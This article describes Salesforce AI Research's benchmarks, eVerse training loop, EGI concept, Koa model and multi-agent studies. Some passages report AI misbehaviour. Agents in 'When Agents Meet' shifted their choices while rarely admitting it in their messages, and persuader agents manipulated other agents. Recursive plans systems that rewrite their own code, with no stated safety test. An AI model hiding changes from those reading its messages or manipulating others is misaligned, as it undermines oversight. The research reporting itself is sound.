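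Some mistakes were basic, such as often entering the same start and end date in Yahoo Finance's price tool, which requires different dates. Letting the models experiment with the tools beforehand helped in some areas but not in others. Irrelevant tools lowered performance further. When the team connected seven servers with a total of 94 tools, Claude 4.0 Sonnet's success rate on map tasks fell from 22.2% to 11.1%. A business that connects an agent to every system it owns could run into the same problem.

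Luo and colleagues later added newer models to their leaderboard, where GPT-5 on a higher reasoning setting reached 44.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 35.1%. LLM Stats' *MCP-Universe* lists 45.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models from 2026 do far better on a similar test with different tasks, *MCP-Atlas* (2026), where the top three passed 78.2% to 82.2% of the tasks. Its researchers attributed nearly two thirds of the failures they diagnosed to reasoning errors, so knowing how to call a tool is no longer the main difficulty.

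Xiong also worked with academic partners, including researchers at the University of Hong Kong, on OSWorld (2024). OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Such an agent could in principle use old office software that has no API.

### eVerse

By autumn 2025 the laboratory had combined its simulated companies, tests and training methods into one system, eVerse, designed as a loop. The software simulates a business, an agent works in it, and the developers score its failures. They then retrain the agent on those failures, with human experts judging its answers, and test it again.

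Much of the work concerned telephone calls. Salesforce generated conversations with background noise, strong accents, bad connections and people talking over each other. Stack Overflow's *Simulating lousy conversations* (2025) presents these simulations as a way to test voice agents without angering real customers. Salesforce said it tested Agentforce Voice, its telephone agent, on thousands of these calls before launch and fixed errors they exposed.

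The best-known result is a rise in success "on enterprise tasks" from 19% to 88%. Salesforce called this "69% better", although it is a gain of 69 percentage points, and did not name the tasks or the model in its announcement. In a pilot with UCSF Health, a San Francisco hospital system, agents trained in eVerse were to help with questions about medical bills. Salesforce said that agents can normally handle the 60–70% of calls to healthcare contact centres that are routine, and that the trained agents' coverage was up to 88% in preliminary evaluations. Coverage is the share of enquiries an agent can deal with, which may differ from the share of tasks it gets right, and neither measures the effect on patients' bills.

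*CRMWeaver* (2025) offers better evidence that this sort of training can work. It trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, for business tasks and tested it on CRMArena-Pro. The model's score rose from 19.9% to 55.6% for the simulated company that sells to businesses and from 20.3% to 57.1% for the one that sells to consumers, about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-turn results. Without reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage, it still reached 49.2% and 48.5%, so most of the gain came from learning from worked examples. The gain was also measured on a known benchmark, and a real company's records could be messier than any simulation.

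### Enterprise General Intelligence

Savarese's broader reason for this testing was that language models have what he called "jagged" intelligence, meaning they can solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones. In a riddle Salesforce uses as an example, a leading model was asked where Christmas comes before Thanksgiving and correctly answered "in the dictionary". Asked where Thanksgiving comes before Christmas, it gave the same answer, when it should have said the calendar. Such mistakes are more serious for a company whose agent handles thousands of refunds than for a person using a chatbot.

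He proposed Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) as the goal, meaning AI that is both capable and consistent at business work. He told Fortune (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most tasks, was "a moving target", and that EGI would be easier to recognise because it could be measured on two axes. Capability is how difficult a job the agent can do, and consistency is how dependably it does it. Salesforce calls an agent with high capability and low consistency a "prodigy", and one that is high in both a "champion".

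One objection to Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) is that it turns a product requirement into a research goal. Every business customer wants reliable software. Salesforce's definition of EGI also includes "seamless integration with existing systems", which is an engineering and sales problem, and calling it a form of general intelligence exaggerates what it is.

Savarese's best reply is that reliability can be measured separately from average success. Researchers can run every task several times and count how often the agent succeeds on all the runs. If $p_i$ is its chance of completing task $i$ and there are $N$ tasks, the expected share that it completes $k$ times in a row is

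$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k$$

Two agents that both average 80% can differ in consistency. If one completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time, it still scores 80% when a task counts only if all three runs succeed. If the other has an 80% chance of completing any task on each run, its score drops to $0.8^3$, or 51%. The first agent is far more useful, because a manager can learn which 20 tasks to give to people.

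Banerjee and colleagues measured this in 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed an average of 85.5% of tasks over three rounds, and 78.2% of tasks in all three. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have completed only about 63% in all three. Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which makes them easier to manage than failures spread evenly across tasks.

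This answers part of the objection, because consistency is a real property that average scores hide, and studying it is research. But Salesforce's definition sets no score at which an agent would count as having EGI, so the target is about as easy to move as the one Savarese criticised. The main results of CRMArena-Pro and MCP-Universe, the laboratory's big benchmarks of 2025, were also average success rates, which mostly measured capability.

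### The laboratory's part in Agentforce

In autumn 2024, Salesforce launched Agentforce, a platform on which customers build and run AI agents for tasks such as answering support questions or following up on sales leads. The laboratory's most direct contribution was its xLAM models. Salesforce said a "significantly more advanced, proprietary version" of the downloadable models was powering Agentforce. It also announced xGen-Sales, a proprietary model trained for sales tasks, which had just finished a pilot.

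It is not publicly clear which steps of an agent's work xLAM handled, or for what share of requests. Agentforce also used OpenAI's models from early on, through the Einstein Trust Layer. In February 2025 Salesforce announced that customers would be able to build agents on Google's Gemini, and in October it expanded its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to bring more of their models to the platform. These general-purpose models were much larger than most of the laboratory's own, and they could handle open-ended conversation and reasoning as well as function calls.

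"The whole company is moving away from being obsessed with models," Savarese told Computer Weekly, and he placed the value in the agents built on top of them. His team divided an agent into memory, a reasoning "brain", a user interface and function calling. The laboratory could supply some of these parts and the tests for the finished agent, while other companies supplied the brain. The laboratory's contribution is easiest to trace in the testing. Agentforce Voice was tested in eVerse before launch, and according to Salesforce, most of the demonstrations at its 2025 Dreamforce conference used synthetic data from CRMArena-Pro.

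## Koa and Xiong's departure, 2026

Xiong, who had run the laboratory's research for most of Savarese's tenure, left in early 2026. That September, Salesforce announced Koa, a reasoning model that the laboratory had helped train for business agents. Koa could take over some of the work that Agentforce had been sending to OpenAI and other companies, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still outperformed it in most of Salesforce's own tests.

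### Xiong's exit and Recursive Superintelligence

The exact date of Xiong's exit is unclear. An unofficial directory, labindex.pages.dev's *Salesforce*, gives only "early 2026". The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026) describes Recursive Superintelligence, which he co-founded, as four months old in mid-May. That puts its start around January, though Xiong may have left Salesforce earlier or later.

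Recursive came out of stealth on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Alphabet's venture arm, GV, led the round with Greycroft, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. The chief executive is Socher, the founder of MetaMind, so Xiong was working with him again. The other co-founders are Yuandong Tian from Meta, Tim Rocktäschel from Google DeepMind, Josh Tobin from OpenAI, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Tim Shi and Jeff Clune. The company had fewer than 30 employees and no product.

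Recursive aims to build AI that improves itself. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by its investor GV, describes a system that finds its own limitations, writes tests for them, rewrites its own code to do better, and then repeats the process. The first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI research before other sciences. The Next Web reported that Recursive planned to launch a "Level 1" autonomous training system in mid-2026. The company had published no technical results when it announced its funding, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. It was therefore impossible to tell whether each round of improvement would make the next one easier or bring smaller gains.

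The launch statement quoted by The Decoder emphasizes speed, calling self-improving AI the "fastest path to superintelligence". The safety language comes from GV, which wrote that the systems would "safely improve their own capabilities" and praised the founders' "commitment to safety". GV also mentioned their earlier work on "rainbow teaming", which generates many different attacks on a model to find its weak points. But GV is an investor and did not describe any test that a system would have to pass before changing its own code.

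This aim is very different from Savarese's Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI), which is about doing known business jobs dependably. Recursive wants its systems to discover things that nobody knows yet, starting with better ways to build AI. It intends them to keep changing how they work, which could easily lose them points for consistency under EGI.

### The laboratory after Xiong

Savarese remained in charge. In August 2026, Salesforce listed three people on the laboratory's "Operational Leadership Team": Itai Asseo for incubation and brand strategy, Audrey Cook for research operations, and Sridhar Raghavan for product management. Cook was also chief of staff. None of them had Xiong's old job of running research, but the list covers operational posts, so Salesforce may have named a successor who does not appear on it.

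The same page describes Savarese as the architect of AI Foundry, the company's "innovation and incubation program". It also mentions his 2026 appointment to the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which provides governments with assessments of evidence about AI.

### How Salesforce trained Koa

Salesforce announced Koa on 15 September 2026 at its Dreamforce conference. The company built it from Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model that anyone can download. That model has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them to produce each word, which makes it cheaper to run, according to Le Recul's *Koa, l'IA maison de Salesforce, « plus forte que GPT-6 »* (2026).

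LeMagIT's *Koa* (2026) credits the Salesforce AI Research teams with training Koa, with help from Nvidia. The technical report, *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), carries the names of both Agentforce and AI Research. Its co-authors include Savarese but not Xiong, who had co-authored the xLAM and APIGen papers.

The team trained Koa on simulated business workflows, starting with specifications written in Agent Script, the language Salesforce customers use to define Agentforce agents. A specification sets out which tools an agent has, how it should handle each kind of request and when to pass a request to a more specialised agent. Software turned these specifications into simulated conversations with customers of different temperaments. A smaller Nvidia model played the customer, imitated the output of the tools and judged the result. Salesforce said the scenarios covered 14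 industries and that it used no customer data.

Accounts of the next step differ. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*, reports that Rohan Kumar, Salesforce's chief platform and engineering officer, said the company had combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. But Chen and colleagues trained Koa by reinforcement learning, starting directly from Nvidia's model. They tried supervised fine-tuning only in a side study, using synthetic examples from a pipeline based on APIGen.

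Their reason was that business conversations usually take several turns. On multi-turn function calling, fine-tuning lowered the Nvidia model's score slightly, from 54.12% to 53.25%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 59.50%. Fine-tuning did slightly better on CRM Bench, a Salesforce test of mostly single-turn requests. Nvidia had already used reinforcement learning on Nemotron, so the results might differ for a model without that training.

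The reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt is compared with the others. In most of Koa's simulations, an attempt's reward was the share of the customer's requests that the judge counted as resolved. The reward dropped to zero if the agent made the same tool call twice in a row.

Suppose that a customer wants to move a delivery and get the delivery fee back, and that the model makes four attempts:

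| Attempt | Reward | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does both | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| Only moves the delivery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only refunds the fee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Does both, but sends the refund call twice in a row | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

The basic form of GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, here 0.5, from each reward. Koa's version leaves out the attempt it is scoring. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, the difference in the last column is

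$$R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The software then divides this by the spread of the other rewards and caps the result. Training makes the words and tool calls of the first attempt more likely and those of the fourth less likely, and the middle two have no effect. If all four attempts had earned the same reward, the team would have discarded the group, because identical rewards don't show what to change. With GRPO, the team also doesn't need to train a second model to predict how well each attempt should go.

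A repeated call can cause harm even when the agent has answered every request, which supports giving it a reward of zero. In a test by Banerjee and colleagues, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice, which left the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The agent's reply looked fine, and only a check of the records caught the error.

Koa went through two rounds of this training, the first in general settings, including healthcare administration and real estate, and the second with Salesforce's own agent specifications and tools. The team used 40 Nvidia B200 chips, a modest number for a model this size, and eight of them ran the simulated customers and judge. The team then compressed the model by storing its parameters as eight-bit numbers, which makes it cheaper to run.

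### Koa's test results

Chen and colleagues tested Koa mainly on Salesforce's own benchmarks. CRMAgentBench has 97 tasks for five kinds of agent, such as customer service and marketing. Another language model plays the customer, and a task counts as passed only if the agent passes every check on its actions, replies and the resulting records. A separate tool-calling benchmark measures how often the model picks the right tool with the right arguments. It has one set of examples labelled by people and one synthetic set judged by language models. Scores below are out of 100.

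| Model | CRMAgentBench | Tool calls, human-labelled | Tool calls, synthetic | CRM Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 78.8 | 90.2 | 90 |
| Koa | 87 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 | 78.2 | 89.7 | 81 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 79 | 81.9 | 84.6 | 84 |

Koa beat the Nvidia model it came from in every column, though only barely on the synthetic tool calls. Its best result was on the human-labelled set, where it beat every other model in the comparison, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 84.2. Some of the gaps are small, such as Koa's lead over GPT-4.1 on CRMAgentBench, which comes to about five of 97 tasks.

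The human-labelled results are also somewhat noisy. The second round of training raised the share of fully correct calls by 1.7 points. Compressing the model afterwards raised its accuracy in choosing the right tool by 1.8 points, although compression normally lowers accuracy slightly. The gain from training on Salesforce's own workflows is plausible, but a difference of one or two points on this benchmark is weak evidence for it.

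Salesforce went further in its marketing, saying that Koa made three times fewer errors than leading models on CRM Bench, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Salesforce launches Koa, a CRM reasoning model built on Nvidia’s Nemotron*. The technical report does not support this. Koa fell 13 points short of a perfect score on CRM Bench, which was better than GPT-4.1 at 19 points short but worse than GPT-5.5 at 10. Salesforce may have counted errors differently for the launch. A week after the launch, Le Recul found another unsupported claim in social media videos, that Koa was stronger than GPT-6 Astra, a model Salesforce had not compared it with.

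Koa also got worse at recognising when none of the available tools fits a request, a skill that matters to businesses. Its score for this on a public function-calling benchmark fell from 71.67% to 63.79%. The largest xLAM model had done well on this skill in 2024. The reward is a likely cause, since the model receives it mostly for resolving requests through tools. Chen and colleagues describe a possible remedy, an exercise in which the simulator withholds a tool the agent needs. The agent then has to explain the problem or ask for more information, and it gets no reward if it changes a record too early.

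### Koa in Salesforce's product strategy

At launch, Salesforce was using Koa internally, including in a Slack agent that helps employees find information. It was also starting pilots with six customers: 1-800Accountant, Baxter Credit Union, Engine, Formula 1, UChicago Medicine and Xero. According to Nordqvist, the company expected Koa to be generally available in its US regions in winter 2026, with an open beta soon afterwards. It had not announced a price.

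Customers can choose Koa in Agentforce, but Salesforce did not release the model's weights. That makes Koa more closed than xLAM, even though Koa began as an open model. Salesforce runs Koa on its own infrastructure, which may appeal to customers who do not want their records to leave Salesforce's systems.

A second product moves Salesforce data in the opposite direction. *Claudeforce*, a Salesforce product page, describes a partnership with Anthropic that lets people use their company's Salesforce data inside Claude, under the company's existing permissions and business rules. The first version was a plugin with 37 skills for salespeople. Pilot customers already had it, and Salesforce planned an open beta for September 2026. Salesforce can therefore earn money from its records and workflows even when a customer prefers another company's model. This fits Savarese's earlier remark that Salesforce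 was becoming less obsessed with models, although Koa shows it still wanted its own.

Salesforce also had an agent platform called AIForce. On 9 October 2026, Benioff announced that it had been renamed SIForce, for "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump's push*). Ten days earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not apply to private companies, and the new name is not evidence that the platform had become more capable. The name also fits poorly with Savarese's preference for EGI over human-level general AI.

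### Agents that deal with other agents

In 2026 the laboratory also studied agents that work together or bargain with one another. Many developers assume that a team of agents will do better than one. Automatic multi-agent systems split up a task, give several agents different roles and combine their work. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six such systems with a much simpler method, in which one model answers a question five times and the most common answer is used.

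The researchers used four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on hard mathematics, science questions, software repairs and web research. The simple method usually matched or beat the automatic teams, which cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was mathematics, where the teams improved results with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Because these tests may have given the agents little to divide up, the researchers wrote 588 problems about investors and 30 days of share prices, such as who would be the first to reach a given profit. A team can work on each investor separately and then compare the results. The automatic systems still did worse than the simple method. A system the researchers designed, with one agent to find prices, another to calculate and ordinary code to coordinate them, did better except when it ran on GPT-4o. In the automatic teams, the agents' roles often overlapped,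 and many teams did little more than answer the same question repeatedly.

The study therefore makes a stronger case against letting software design the team than against teams in general. The version accepted for the NeurIPS conference has "Automatically Orchestrated" in its title, which fits the evidence better. The laboratory has not abandoned automatic design. Two of the researchers also worked on Orch-RM, a method for training the software that coordinates agents. Salesforce (2026) reports that the method raised accuracy by up to 8%.

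Agents working for different companies may also try to influence each other. The laboratory's *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published on 4 December, describes three sets of experiments. The first ran 4,400 simulations of social networks with 18 to 42 members, in which one or two agents tried to change the others' opinions. A single persuader could shift a whole network, because the agents it convinced began repeating its argument. When an opponent was added, 57.8% of GPT-4o agents became polarised, about three times the rate with one persuader. Agents openly admitted a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of messages, although separate checks showed that their choices had changed. A company that reads only its agents' messages could easily miss these changes.

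The second set covered 450 scenarios and six models that can process images. A seller's agent tried to persuade a buyer's agent to switch from its first choice, for example from a BMW to a Tesla. Commercial persuasion was about 17% more effective with images than with text alone. With misinformation, a written description of a misleading image made the models more cautious, but the image itself made them easier to persuade.

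In the third, agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, warranty and delivery date. Agents with information about the other side identified its priorities with more than 70% accuracy but used that knowledge poorly. Sellers conceded preferred models, colours and interiors while changing the final price by less than $1,000. When the researchers told sellers what the buyer cared about most, the sellers got worse deals, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%.
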